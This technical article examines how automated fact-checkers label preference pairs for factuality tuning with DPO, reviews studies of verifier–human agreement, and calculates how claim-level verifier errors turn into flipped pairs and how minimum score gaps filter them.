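# Verifier errors, label noise and minimum score gaps in factuality preference training

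## How factuality preference pairs are made and where wrong labels come from

Language models write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. Factuality tuning is further training that aims to make the false ones rarer. In one widely used form, the model writes several answers to the same question, an automated fact-checker scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable relative to the lower-scoring ones. No person checks the answers or the scores. This saves the cost of human labeling, but it also lets the fact-checker's mistakes into the training data, so in some pairs the less accurate answer is labeled as the better one.

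For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about four dollars to check each short biography. At that rate, checking the 2,960 training biographies in the example below by hand would cost nearly $12,000.

### From a prompt to a ranked pair

The example is an often-reused recipe that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They used 296 well-known people with Wikipedia pages for training and another 59 for testing. For each person in the training set, they randomly sampled ten short biographies from Llama-1-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, so the ten differ in what they assert.

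GPT-3.5 then split every biography into claims, which are short statements that a reader can check individually. In the paper's example, a biography opens by saying that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and calls him a flutist (he is a cellist). The first two claims from it are that he was born in 1951 and that he was born in Paris.

Next, a verifier checked each claim. "Verifier" here means the whole automated system that retrieves evidence and marks a claim as supported or not. Tian and colleagues used FActScore, the system that Min and colleagues had built, with Wikipedia as the evidence and a fine-tuned Llama-1-7B to give the verdicts. A response's score is simple:

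score = (claims marked as supported) / (all claims in the response)

This number estimates the response's factual precision, the share of its claims that are true. It would equal that share if the verifier were perfect and the encyclopedia complete. It measures only precision, so a biography with just two claims, both correct, scores 100%.

The last step compares every response with every other response to the same prompt. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen one. The difference between the two scores is the score gap. Where it is zero, the pair is a tie, and the recipe drops it. For m prompts with n responses each, the number of pairs is

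m·C(n,2) − k

where C(n,2) = n(n−1)/2 counts the ways to pick two responses out of n, and k is the number of ties. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 prompts make 296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs before the ties go. The same authors built a second dataset from questions about medical conditions (150 conditions, six questions each, six answers per question), which gives 900 × 15 = 13,500 by the same formula.

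Any difference in score is enough to form a preference pair. Suppose one biography has 12 of its 17 claims marked as supported, a score of 70.6%, and another has 17 of 24, a score of 70.8%. The second biography becomes the chosen response, and the pair gets the same label as one with scores of 95% and 30%.

### What DPO does with a pair

Training on preferences used to take two stages: fit a reward model that predicts which response people prefer, then improve the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs themselves can do the same job. Their method, DPO, minimises

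L = − average over all pairs of log σ(z)

z = β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ]

The symbols are these:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y after the prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO. In the recipe of Tian and colleagues, that copy has already gone through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled responses, the bad ones included.
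- β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- z is the DPO margin: β times the distance that training has moved the log-probability difference between chosen and rejected away from its value under the reference model.

At the first step the two models are identical, so z is 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The size of the push is proportional to σ(−z), which starts at one half, falls to about 0.05 once z reaches 3, and rises to about 0.95 if z sinks to −3. The strongest pushes therefore come from pairs that the model still orders against their labels. This is efficient when the label is right, but a wrong label produces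 an equally strong push towards the falser text.

The verifier's scores decide which response is y⁺ but do not appear in the formula, so a gap of 0.2 points has the same effect on the loss as a gap of 65 points. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' terms, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the chosen response's probability, and notes that it is not always a problem. "Raises the chosen response" therefore describes the push on a single pair, and does not guarantee that the trained model will give that response a higher probability.

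The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality and that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the difference in quality. Labels should therefore be close to a coin toss for pairs of nearly equal quality and nearly unanimous for very unequal pairs. Whether a verifier's labels follow that pattern depends on where its mistakes fall.

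### What the recipe achieved

In 2023, DPO on the verifier's pairs raised the share of correct claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies of the test people to 89.5%, from 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Correct claims per biography rose from 12.19 to 17.06 and incorrect ones fell from 5.19 to 2.00, so the improvement did not come from saying less. On the medical questions, the share of correct claims rose from 63.5% to 78.3%.

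FActScore produced both the training labels and these percentages, which is a concern, but human raters also found a tuned Llama-1 model more accurate than the model it started from. A second variant in the same paper consulted no evidence when scoring claims. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. Training on pairs built from these scores still raised the share of correct claims in Llama-2's biographies to 84.6%, although the number of correct claims fell slightly, from 12.19 to 11.31. Labels therefore don't have to be clean for training on them to help, but it is harder to say how clean they must be.

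This way of making pairs is still in use, though both models are long out of date. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) repeated it in a pilot study with 495 people, using all 45 pairs per person and again discarding ties. Later versions select pairs more strictly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) keeps a pair only if the scores differ enough and the lengths are similar, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) takes the pair with the widest score gap among eight responses of comparable length. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) applies a set of thresholds to pairs of patient summaries, then trains on those that pass with the standard DPO loss. The same kind of score is also used in online reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers as it produces them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026)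 uses two such methods as baselines.

### Where an error can enter

Problems can start when a response is split into claims. When Min and colleagues gave human experts the claims that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, had extracted, the experts split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. One of their sample sentences, which lists television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia appeared, yields eight claims, including that ASAP is a TV show. That claim is true and easy to support, but it isn't about Garcia. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated the claims that four methods drew from 25 responses. FActScore's method covered the content well but scored close to zero on uniqueness because its claims overlapped heavily.

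When claims overlap, the verifier evaluates the same content more than once, as *MedScore* (2025) points out, and this distorts the score. A response with seven true claims and three false ones scores 70%. If the splitter lists one of the false claims three times, the score drops to 7/12, or 58%, and if it lists a true one three times instead, the score rises to 75%, although no verdict has changed in either case. If the splitter is too coarse, a statement with several parts can pass as a unit when the evidence covers only some of them, as Magomere and colleagues saw in their error analysis.

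Retrieval is the next source of wrong labels, and it caused most of the errors in one small sample. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by a verifier that ran on ChatGPT and read five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person the claim was about. In 70% of the cases, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. A typical example is a false claim that an actor appeared in a film. No single passage states that the actor wasn't in it, so a checker has to read the whole page. In another 17%, ChatGPT judged the claim correctly when given only the relevant passage, but incorrectly when given other passages too. Only one of the 30 cases was a plain misjudgement with the right passage available.

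Better retrieval cannot fix gaps in the source itself. The same team took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the rest of the web. They found support for three, including one about a memoir that the subject had published. The sample is too small to give a firm rate, but these errors always lower the score of a response that mentions a true fact missing from the source, so training would teach the model to leave such facts out.

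The verifier can make two kinds of error. The false-support rate, f, is the share of false claims that it marks as supported, and the false-rejection rate, r, is the share of true claims that it marks as unsupported. In an example of false support from Min and colleagues, several verifiers accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured false-support rates between 36% and 66% for five established search-based verifiers on a benchmark with human labels.

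The score then averages the verdicts over a small number of claims. In the Tian experiments, a biography written after supervised fine-tuning contained about 26 claims for Llama-1 and 17 for Llama-2, so changing one verdict moves the score by roughly 4 points for Llama-1 and 6 for Llama-2. Over hundreds of biographies, false supports and false rejections can offset each other, so a verifier may estimate a model's average quite well, but there are far fewer errors to offset each other within a single biography. The average also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong nationality counts as much as a wrong date for a minor award.

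Comparing scores can turn a small scoring error into a wrong label. The two biographies scored 70.6% and 70.8%. If the verifier wrongly rejected one true claim in the first, its score should have been 13/17, or 76.5%, and the label is backwards. Because each response is compared with nine others, one wrong score can make up to nine labels wrong. Wrong labels in this kind of data therefore cluster around particular responses rather than occurring independently across pairs. Lin and colleagues found only a loose match between their own factuality scorer and human annotation in how they ordered whole responses (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

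Many wrong verdicts don't change the ranking. If two biographies of similar length repeat the same falsehood and the verifier accepts it in both, both scores rise by a similar amount and their order usually stays the same. When the scores are far apart, such as 95% and 30%, the verifier can make many mistakes before the order reverses.

### Flipped pairs, ties and near-equal pairs

A flipped pair is one in which the response labelled chosen is less factual than the one labelled rejected. The flip rate, ε, is the share of flipped pairs in a dataset.

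A tie occurs when the verifier gives both responses the same score, so the pair has no preference label that could be wrong. The responses may still differ in factuality, in which case dropping the tie discards a usable comparison. Two equally factual responses sometimes receive different scores, and the pair then enters training with a label that is neither right nor wrong, because neither response is more factual.

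Some pairs differ very little in true accuracy, say 80% against 81%. A verifier that misjudges one claim in twenty can order them either way. A wrong order counts towards the flip rate ε as much as any other error, but a model that learns to prefer the 80% response loses very little accuracy. A flip rate of 20% could therefore describe a dataset whose mislabelled pairs are nearly equal, or one that repeatedly teaches the model to prefer a biography that is 40% true to one that is 90% true. People who build these datasets see only the gap between the verifier's scores, and they don't know the true difference unless someone checks the claims by hand.

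In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use a true-or-false factuality label for each response and swap the chosen and rejected responses when only the rejected one is labeled true. They give extra emphasis to pairs whose labels differ and use ordinary DPO when the labels match. Swapping corrects pairs that rewarded fluency or confidence over accuracy, but it can't correct errors in the factuality labels, because those labels determine which pairs are swapped.

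## Agreement studies: how often verifiers and human annotators disagree

Finding out how many of a verifier's verdicts are wrong requires people to check the same claims. Several research groups have done this on samples ranging from a few hundred claims to about 16,000, and their headline figures range from 72% agreement to just over 90%. Most of these figures count matching verdicts on single claims, while others compare average scores for a whole model. Very few compare how people and the verifier rank whole responses, although preference training uses only that ranking.

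### What "90% accurate" leaves out

A verifier with a false-support rate f of 10% and a false-rejection rate r of 10% is 90% accurate on any set of claims, but the share of its rejections that are correct depends on how many of the claims are true. If 500 of 1,000 claims are true, it rejects 450 false claims and 50 true ones, so 90% of its rejections are correct. If 900 are true, it rejects 90 false claims and 90 true ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. Approving every claim in that second set would also be 90% accurate.

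Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for part of this. For two raters who label the same items, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. In the second case the verifier approves 82% of the claims, so p_e = 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756 and κ = 0.59.

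| Claims and verifier | Accuracy | f | r | Rejections that are right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% true, equal error rates | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% true, equal error rates | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 90% true, approves everything | 90% | 100% | 0% | none made | 0 |

Fleiss's κ and Krippendorff's α apply the same idea to more than two raters. Balanced accuracy, another common measure, averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. It therefore equals 1 − (f + r)/2 and doesn't depend on the proportion of claims that are supported, but it doesn't show which of the two error rates is larger.

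The studies also differ in what their negative label means. Annotators usually judge whether the evidence provided supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports a human study of 320 claims in which people found 144 unsupported. The evidence contradicted only nine of these and was inconclusive for the other 135. The false-support rates below are therefore shares of the claims that people marked as unsupported, some of which may be true.

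### Verdicts on single claims

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, March 2024) reports the largest comparison. It tested SAFE, a verifier that looks up each claim with Google Search, against the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected for biographies. SAFE agreed with the human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims.

Three months later, Song and colleagues covered more kinds of text, drawing 320 claims from answers to eight types of prompt, including history questions, biographies and continuations of recent non-fiction books. Three annotators read up to ten search results per claim and marked it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Four language models then judged the same claims from the same search results. The published scores are F1 values for each class, but the counts can be recovered from these and the class totals (176 supported,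 144 not). GPT-4o, the model the team adopted, passed 57 of the unsupported claims (f = 40%) and rejected 7 of the supported ones (r = 4%), for an overall accuracy of 80%.

All four models wrongly passed more claims than they wrongly rejected. GPT-4 passed 64 unsupported claims, Mixtral 63 and Claude 3 Opus 47, and none of the four rejected more than 15 supported ones when they had two labels to choose from. The wording of the task mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o passed 72 of the 144 unsupported claims when it could answer only "supported" or "unsupported", and 57 when it could also answer "inconclusive".

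Because people and models saw identical search results, this test leaves out every error that comes from poor retrieval. So does LLM-AggreFact, a 2024 benchmark that pools ten human-labelled datasets in which each claim comes with its document. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced accuracies on this benchmark. GPT-4 scores highest at 75.3%, followed by the paper's own eight-billion-parameter verifier and the much smaller MiniCheck-FT5, both at 74.7%, and Claude 3 Opus at 74.1%. A balanced accuracy of 75% means that f and r add up to about 50%, even when the verifier is given the right document. GPT-4's results also vary widely by dataset, from 87.8% on REVEAL to 59.2% on ExpertQA, where chance is 50%. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is of historical interest only.

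Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, made the task harder by giving verifiers very long sources. One of their two datasets has 734 claims from summaries of novels and other books averaging 118,000 tokens (word pieces). The other has 560 claims from answers to questions about the news, with a collection of 1,479 articles as the source. Human labels say whether the source fully supports each claim. VeriTrail traces a claim back through the intermediate summaries towards the original text, and stops after a chosen number of negative verdicts in a row. The table compares its error rates with those of GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages and GPT-4.1 Mini with the sources in its prompt.

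| Verifier | Claims | Supported, per human labels | f | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, search results (Song and colleagues) | 320, mixed | 55% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, search results (Song and colleagues) | 320, mixed | 55% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, retrieved passages | 734, books | 86% | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, retrieved passages | 560, news | 74% | 43% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, long prompt | 734, books | 86% | 82% | 1% |
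| GPT-4.1 Mini, long prompt | 560, news | 74% | 71% | 6% |
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative | 734, books | 86% | 14% | 17% |
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative | 560, news | 74% | 10% | 24% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three negatives | 734, books | 86% | 29% | 4% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three negatives | 560, news | 74% | 44% | 3% |

GPT-4.1 Mini's results on the books illustrate the base-rate problem. The model agreed with the human labels on roughly 87% of claims, but approving every claim would have scored 86%. Its false-support rate, the share of unsupported claims it marked as supported, was 82%.

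The VeriTrail rows show that much of the balance between the two errors is a design choice. The same model with the same prompts passed 10% or 44% of the unsupported news claims, depending on how many negative verdicts it needed to reject a claim. Teams that build preference pairs can make this choice too, though few report considering it. Most of the verifiers above lean towards approval, and the five search-based verifiers tested by Zheng and colleagues also approved many false claims.

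A model with web search also made many errors in the other direction, rejecting true claims. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a version of GPT-4o with web search label claims from long answers as true, false or unverifiable. Its "true" verdicts were right 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" verdicts were right only about 40% of the time. These are shares of verdicts, so they are not 1 − f and 1 − r. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 78% for the answers of one model, Llama 3B. If all three numbers describe the same claims, the verifier called about 76% of them true, approved about 44% of the false claims (f) and rejected about 17% of the true ones (r). People then checked every negative verdict and corrected the wrong ones, which raised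 accuracy to 91%. When most claims are true, negative verdicts are therefore the ones to check by hand, although this doesn't catch false claims that the verifier approved.

### Two high figures and the selection behind them

The two most recent studies report the highest agreement, but in both, a filter or a human had already dealt with the hard cases.

In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) had four small models answer factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. The answers averaged only 24.5 tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each marked every claim as correct or incorrect, using three short passages from a relevant Wikipedia page. The team discarded every answer in which the two GPT models disagreed on any claim. This removed a quarter of the answers but 39% of the claims, because longer answers contain more claims to disagree on. On 200 of the remaining answers, the automatic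 labels agreed with those of two human annotators at κ = 0.82 and 0.85.

The two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.92 on these answers, compared with 0.80 on a random sample taken before filtering. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the automatic labels are nearly as consistent with people as people are with each other. That conclusion is generous, because 1 − κ is 0.08 between the two people and 0.15 to 0.18 between either person and the models. If the label frequencies are similar, 1 − κ is proportional to the rate of disagreement, so the models disagreed with a person about twice as often as the other person did. The figures also don't measure how accurate the labels would be on the discarded answers, which a pipeline that scores every response for training would have to label too.

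*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, September 2026) reported 90.3% agreement between automated labels and human consensus on 300 claims (κ = 0.87). The claims come from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, for example that a paper lacks a certain experiment, and are labelled supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. The automated labels were cautious. They were weaker than "supported" for 12 of the 77 claims that people called supported, and were "supported" for four of the 223 others. If the labels are reduced to supported against everything else, f is 2% and r is 16%. Of the 29 disagreements, 20 involved the "partially supported" label and only three were outright reversals.

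However, a person helped produce these labels. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled all 800 claims in the full benchmark and agreed on 60% of them, and a human annotator settled the other 40%. The 90.3% is therefore the agreement between people and a process in which a person had already settled the difficult claims. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues ran five models as stand-alone verifiers on the 300 claims, the best reached an accuracy of 37.7%.

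Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the evidence rather than in the judge. The labelling process that included a human used the discussion between authors and reviewers, while the stand-alone verifiers read the paper. The team had also labelled all 800 claims a second time from the papers, using the same two models and again having a human resolve disputes. The two sets of labels match on 175 claims, or 21.9%. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat these matches as a high-confidence subset, but the label frequencies alone would produce 20.4% agreement by chance. That puts κ at about 0.02, so the same labelling process gave practically unrelated verdicts when it used different documents. Biographies and Wikipedia are less contentious than a paper's merits, but a verifier there can also differ from a human simply because the human read a different page.

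### The order of whole responses

Lin and colleagues are among the few to have tested whether a verifier ranks responses as people do. Before they trained with *FLAME*, they had several candidate verifiers count the errors in responses that people had already annotated for errors. They then compared each verifier's ranking with the human ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau).

Kendall's measure looks at every possible pair of items. A pair is concordant if both lists put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n items and no ties,

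τ = (C − D) / (n(n−1)/2)

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and random order gives about 0. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

The adopted verifier's τ of 0.34 means that it orders about one pair in three opposite to a human. The Tian recipe, for example, has 45 pairs per person. If the verifier ordered 30 of them the same way as a human and 15 the opposite way, τ would be 0.33.

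The adopted version, which split responses into claims and had a 7B Llama model check them against ten retrieved passages, did better than the alternatives. With five passages, τ fell to 0.32. A 70B model with ten passages reached only 0.31, so its size did not make up for lacking the smaller model's training on a broad collection of language tasks. When the 7B model checked whole sentences instead of claims, τ dropped to 0.25 with ten passages and 0.20 with five, plausibly because a sentence with three wrong dates counts as a single error, the same as a sentence with one.

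The one-third figure does not measure the flip rate in FLAME's training data, because the test ranked responses by their number of errors, whereas training used the share of claims that are correct. These measures can rank the same two responses differently. A response with 3 errors in 30 claims has more errors than one with 2 in 5, but its factual precision is higher (90% against 60%). The test also seems to have ranked responses to many different instructions in one list, whereas training compares only answers to the same instruction. The arithmetic above ignores ties, which must have been common because error counts are small whole numbers. Lin and colleagues give no sample size, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.31 could be noise. Their training pairs joined the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and a verifier is less likely to reverse such a pair than an arbitrary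 one.

Even with these reservations, the result is useful alongside the claim-level figures, because it indicates that a verifier that judges 80% of claims correctly might rank responses much less reliably than one would expect from that figure.

### Averages over a whole model

Verifiers have appeared accurate from the start when used to estimate a whole model's average score. In the 2023 FActScore paper, Min and colleagues had people check biographies by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, then compared each system's average human score with the automatic estimate. Their best estimators came within two percentage points of the human scores. Many later papers, including FLAME, cite FActScore's close match with human judgment as a reason to rely on it.

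Offsetting errors make such a match possible even if the individual verdicts are poor. If a share p of a model's claims is true, the verifier's expected score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

If 80% of a model's claims are true, and a verifier accepts 20% of false claims (f) and rejects 5% of true ones (r), then out of 10,000 claims it rejects 400 true ones and accepts 400 false ones. The estimated share of true claims is still exactly 80%, even though 800 verdicts are wrong.

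Verifier errors that cancel in an average can still reverse a ranking. Suppose one response has 18 true claims out of 20 and another has 16. If the verifier rejects two true claims in the first and accepts two false ones in the second, the scores become 16/20 and 18/20. The average is still the correct 85%, but the order is reversed. Agreement on averages therefore can't rule out reversals, and how often they happen at given error rates has to be calculated.

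How far the errors cancel also depends on the share of the model's claims that are true. The same verifier would give a score of 65% to a model with 60% true claims and 91% to one with 95%. The measured improvement between the two would be 26 points instead of 35. A verifier whose average score is accurate for one model can therefore be inaccurate for another, or for the same model after training, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

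### How far people agree with each other

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, but annotators also disagree among themselves, at rates that are not negligible compared with the verifiers' error rates. When Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their biographies to two annotators each, the two agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. In the study by Fadeeva and colleagues, one person's labels matched another's on 87% of claims. The two annotators who checked the 300 peer-review claims had detailed guidelines and worked examples, and they agreed much more closely (κ of about 0.96).

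Song and colleagues had three people label 50 of their claims. All three agreed on 41 of them, two out of three on another seven, and on the last two claims everyone chose a different label. Fleiss's κ was 0.73. The team went through the nine disputed claims and found four causes:

- **Plain mistakes.** One annotator accepted that Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism because of a search result about a different writer, Guillermo Sucre.
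- **Ambiguous wording.** A claim said that parents "can" choose traits such as eye color. The sources said they "could" in theory, which was enough for two annotators but not for the third. Another claim named a Jessica Barboza, and there are several people of that name.
- **Long claims with linked parts.** One said that a victory in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. It resists splitting, and its parts are not equally easy to confirm.
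- **Indirect evidence.** A claim said that the disposal of radioactive waste aims at ensuring public health. The source listed protection of the general population among the safety objectives, and one annotator did not accept this as support.

Adding more annotators would fix only the disagreements caused by mistakes. For the other three causes, a majority vote selects one defensible reading, and a verifier that selects another defensible one is counted as wrong.

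In Metropolitansky and Larson's news data, agreement varied with the claim. Four hired annotators and one of the authors labelled the claims, and could tick a box when they felt unsure. Krippendorff's α was 0.49 overall. It was 0.68, still well short of perfect agreement, on the 56% of claims where nobody ticked the box, and 0.38 on the rest. The corresponding figures were 0.55 and 0.21 in AmbiFC, an earlier study with the same kind of question and passages of at most 20 sentences. For 19% of the claims in the news data, the final label is the author's own, because the annotators had no majority, lacked a relevant article, or, in the authors' view, misapplied the instructions or missed evidence.

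Some datasets count a partly supported claim as factual, and others count it as unsupported. Xie and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency explains why ordinary training on public datasets left their verifier slightly worse on WiCE, where more than half of the examples are partly supported. Dentan and colleagues began with a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims, but dropped it after finding that it caused most of the disagreements. Dropping the label raises the agreement figure, but it forces a "correct" or "incorrect" label onto claims that are still ambiguous.

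Even a few annotator errors can also inflate the measured false-support rate when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 860 of 1,000 claims are true, and annotators catch all 140 false ones but wrongly reject 3% of the true ones. They would then label 166 claims unsupported, 26 of which are true. A perfect verifier would approve those 26, giving it a measured false-support rate of 16%. The 30% to 40% rates in the table may partly reflect such errors, especially on the book data, where only about one claim in seven is unsupported. Annotator error of this size can't account for GPT-4.1 Mini's 82%.

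Wei and colleagues tried to measure the share of human error directly. They took 100 of the claims on which SAFE and the annotators disagreed, researched each one again on the open web, and sided with SAFE in 76 cases. If the 72% of verdicts on which both sides agreed were all correct, SAFE would be wrong on about 7% of claims and the annotators on at least 21%. However, the new judges were SAFE's own developers, and the original annotators had used only Wikipedia. A label that was right according to Wikipedia could be wrong according to the wider web, so a good part of that 21% may reflect the narrower source rather than carelessness. Wei and colleagues also re-examined only disagreements, so they could not detect errors that SAFE and the annotators shared.

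Disputed claims affect preference data more than their number suggests. Two answers to the same question often share most of their easy facts, so the difference in their scores may come from one or two claims on which careful people would disagree. A second annotator could reverse the label on such a pair without anyone having made a mistake.

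## Calculation: from wrong claim verdicts to flipped pairs

A basic probability model can convert error rates on single claims into an expected share of flipped pairs. The model used here assumes that every false claim has the same chance f of passing, that every true claim has the same chance r of being rejected, and that verdicts are independent. The inputs (f = 0.3, r = 0.1 and 20 claims per response) are illustrative values within the range that the agreement studies found, and they don't describe any particular verifier.

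### Errors shrink the gap between two scores

The earlier formula for a model's expected score, p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, also holds for a single response with a true precision of p. Rearranged, it is

expected score = f + (1 − r − f)p

With the illustrative rates this is 0.3 + 0.6p. A response with a true precision of 0.8 scores 0.78 on average, and one with 0.7 scores 0.72. The constant f drops out when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

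expected score gap = (1 − r − f) × true gap

A true gap of ten points therefore becomes six. The factor 1 − r − f is called Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that marks true and false claims as supported equally often.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the standard correction based on this relation to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 estimated how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives that if a judge has the same error rates for two models, the difference in their judged accuracy is J times the true difference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses the same factor to describe the expected reward for a single answer in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows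 that in an idealised form of this training, the model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative.

As long as J is positive, the more factual response still has the higher expected score after shrinkage. Under these assumptions, reversals come from random variation in the individual verdicts.

### The chance of a reversed order

A verdict on a true claim has variance r(1 − r), and a verdict on a false claim has variance f(1 − f). Averaging n independent verdicts gives

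variance of the score = [p·r(1 − r) + (1 − p)·f(1 − f)] / n

Only the verdicts vary here, because the question is which of two fixed responses is more factual. For a true precision of 0.8, the variance of the score is (0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21)/20 = 0.0057, and for 0.7 it is 0.0063. The variances of independent errors add, so the score gap has a variance of 0.0120 and a standard deviation of 0.110, nearly twice the expected gap of 0.06.

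If the score gap roughly follows a normal distribution, then

chance of a reversed order ≈ Φ( −(expected score gap) / √(v₁ + v₂) )

where v₁ and v₂ are the two variances and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For precisions of 0.8 and 0.7 this is Φ(−0.55), or 29%. For 0.8 and 0.5 the expected gap is 0.18, the standard deviation is 0.115, and the chance falls to 6%.

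The chance of a reversal can also be calculated exactly. The first response has 16 true claims, each of which passes with probability 0.9, and four false ones, each of which passes with probability 0.3. The second has 14 true claims and six false ones, with the same pass probabilities. Summing over all combinations of verdicts gives a reversed order in 21.6% of cases and a tie in 15.6%. The normal curve has no ties and effectively counts half of them as reversals, so its estimate is about 21.6% plus half of 15.6%, or 29%. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) counts ties the same way in its bound on the chance of misranking two papers from noisy reviews. For responses with precisions of 0.8 and 0.5, the exact figures are 3.8% reversed and 5.0% tied.

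The false rejection rate matters more than the false support rate because most claims in these responses are true, so there are more chances for a false rejection. Swapping the two rates, so that r = 0.3 and f = 0.1, leaves J at 0.6 but raises the 29% to 33%.

The closest published derivation comes from video recommendation. *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks videos by predicted user reactions and assumes independent normal errors in the log-odds of each prediction. It estimates the chance that a pair is in the wrong order as Φ(−gap/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)), where σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the error variances of the two items. The form is the same, but *DrEM* uses the observed gap because the true gap is unknown.

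If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance of a wrong label is one half for equally factual responses and falls smoothly as the true gap in factuality grows. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO assumes much the same pattern. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators that follow this pattern, labelling a pair correctly with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true difference in quality and β is the annotator's reliability. Independent verifier errors would therefore produce roughly the kind of noise that DPO's derivation allows for.

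### Dropping ties and requiring a minimum gap

The exact distribution also shows the effect of common selection rules. With 20 claims per response, a minimum score gap of 0.10 requires the two responses to differ by at least two supported claims.

| Rule | 0.8 and 0.7: pairs kept | Of these, flipped | 0.8 and 0.5: pairs kept | Of these, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 84% | 26% | 95% | 4.0% |
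| Gap of at least 0.10 | 55% | 19% | 84% | 1.7% |
| Gap of at least 0.15 | 32% | 14% | 69% | 0.7% |
| Gap of at least 0.20 | 16% | 10% | 52% | 0.2% |

Dropping ties removes no flipped pairs, so the flipped share rises from 21.6% of all pairs to 26% of those kept. Requiring a minimum score gap does remove flipped pairs, but a minimum of 0.20 discards 84% of the pairs whose true gap is small, and one in ten of those that remain is still flipped.

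A threshold reduces flipped pairs partly by changing which true gaps enter the data. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of the two kinds of pair. The flip rate is 14% when only ties are dropped and 9% with a minimum gap of 0.10. The threshold lowers the share of pairs with a narrow true gap from 47% to 40%, which by itself would reduce the flip rate to just under 13%. Most of the improvement in this pool occurs because, at any given true gap, a wide observed gap is more likely than a narrow one to have the correct sign.

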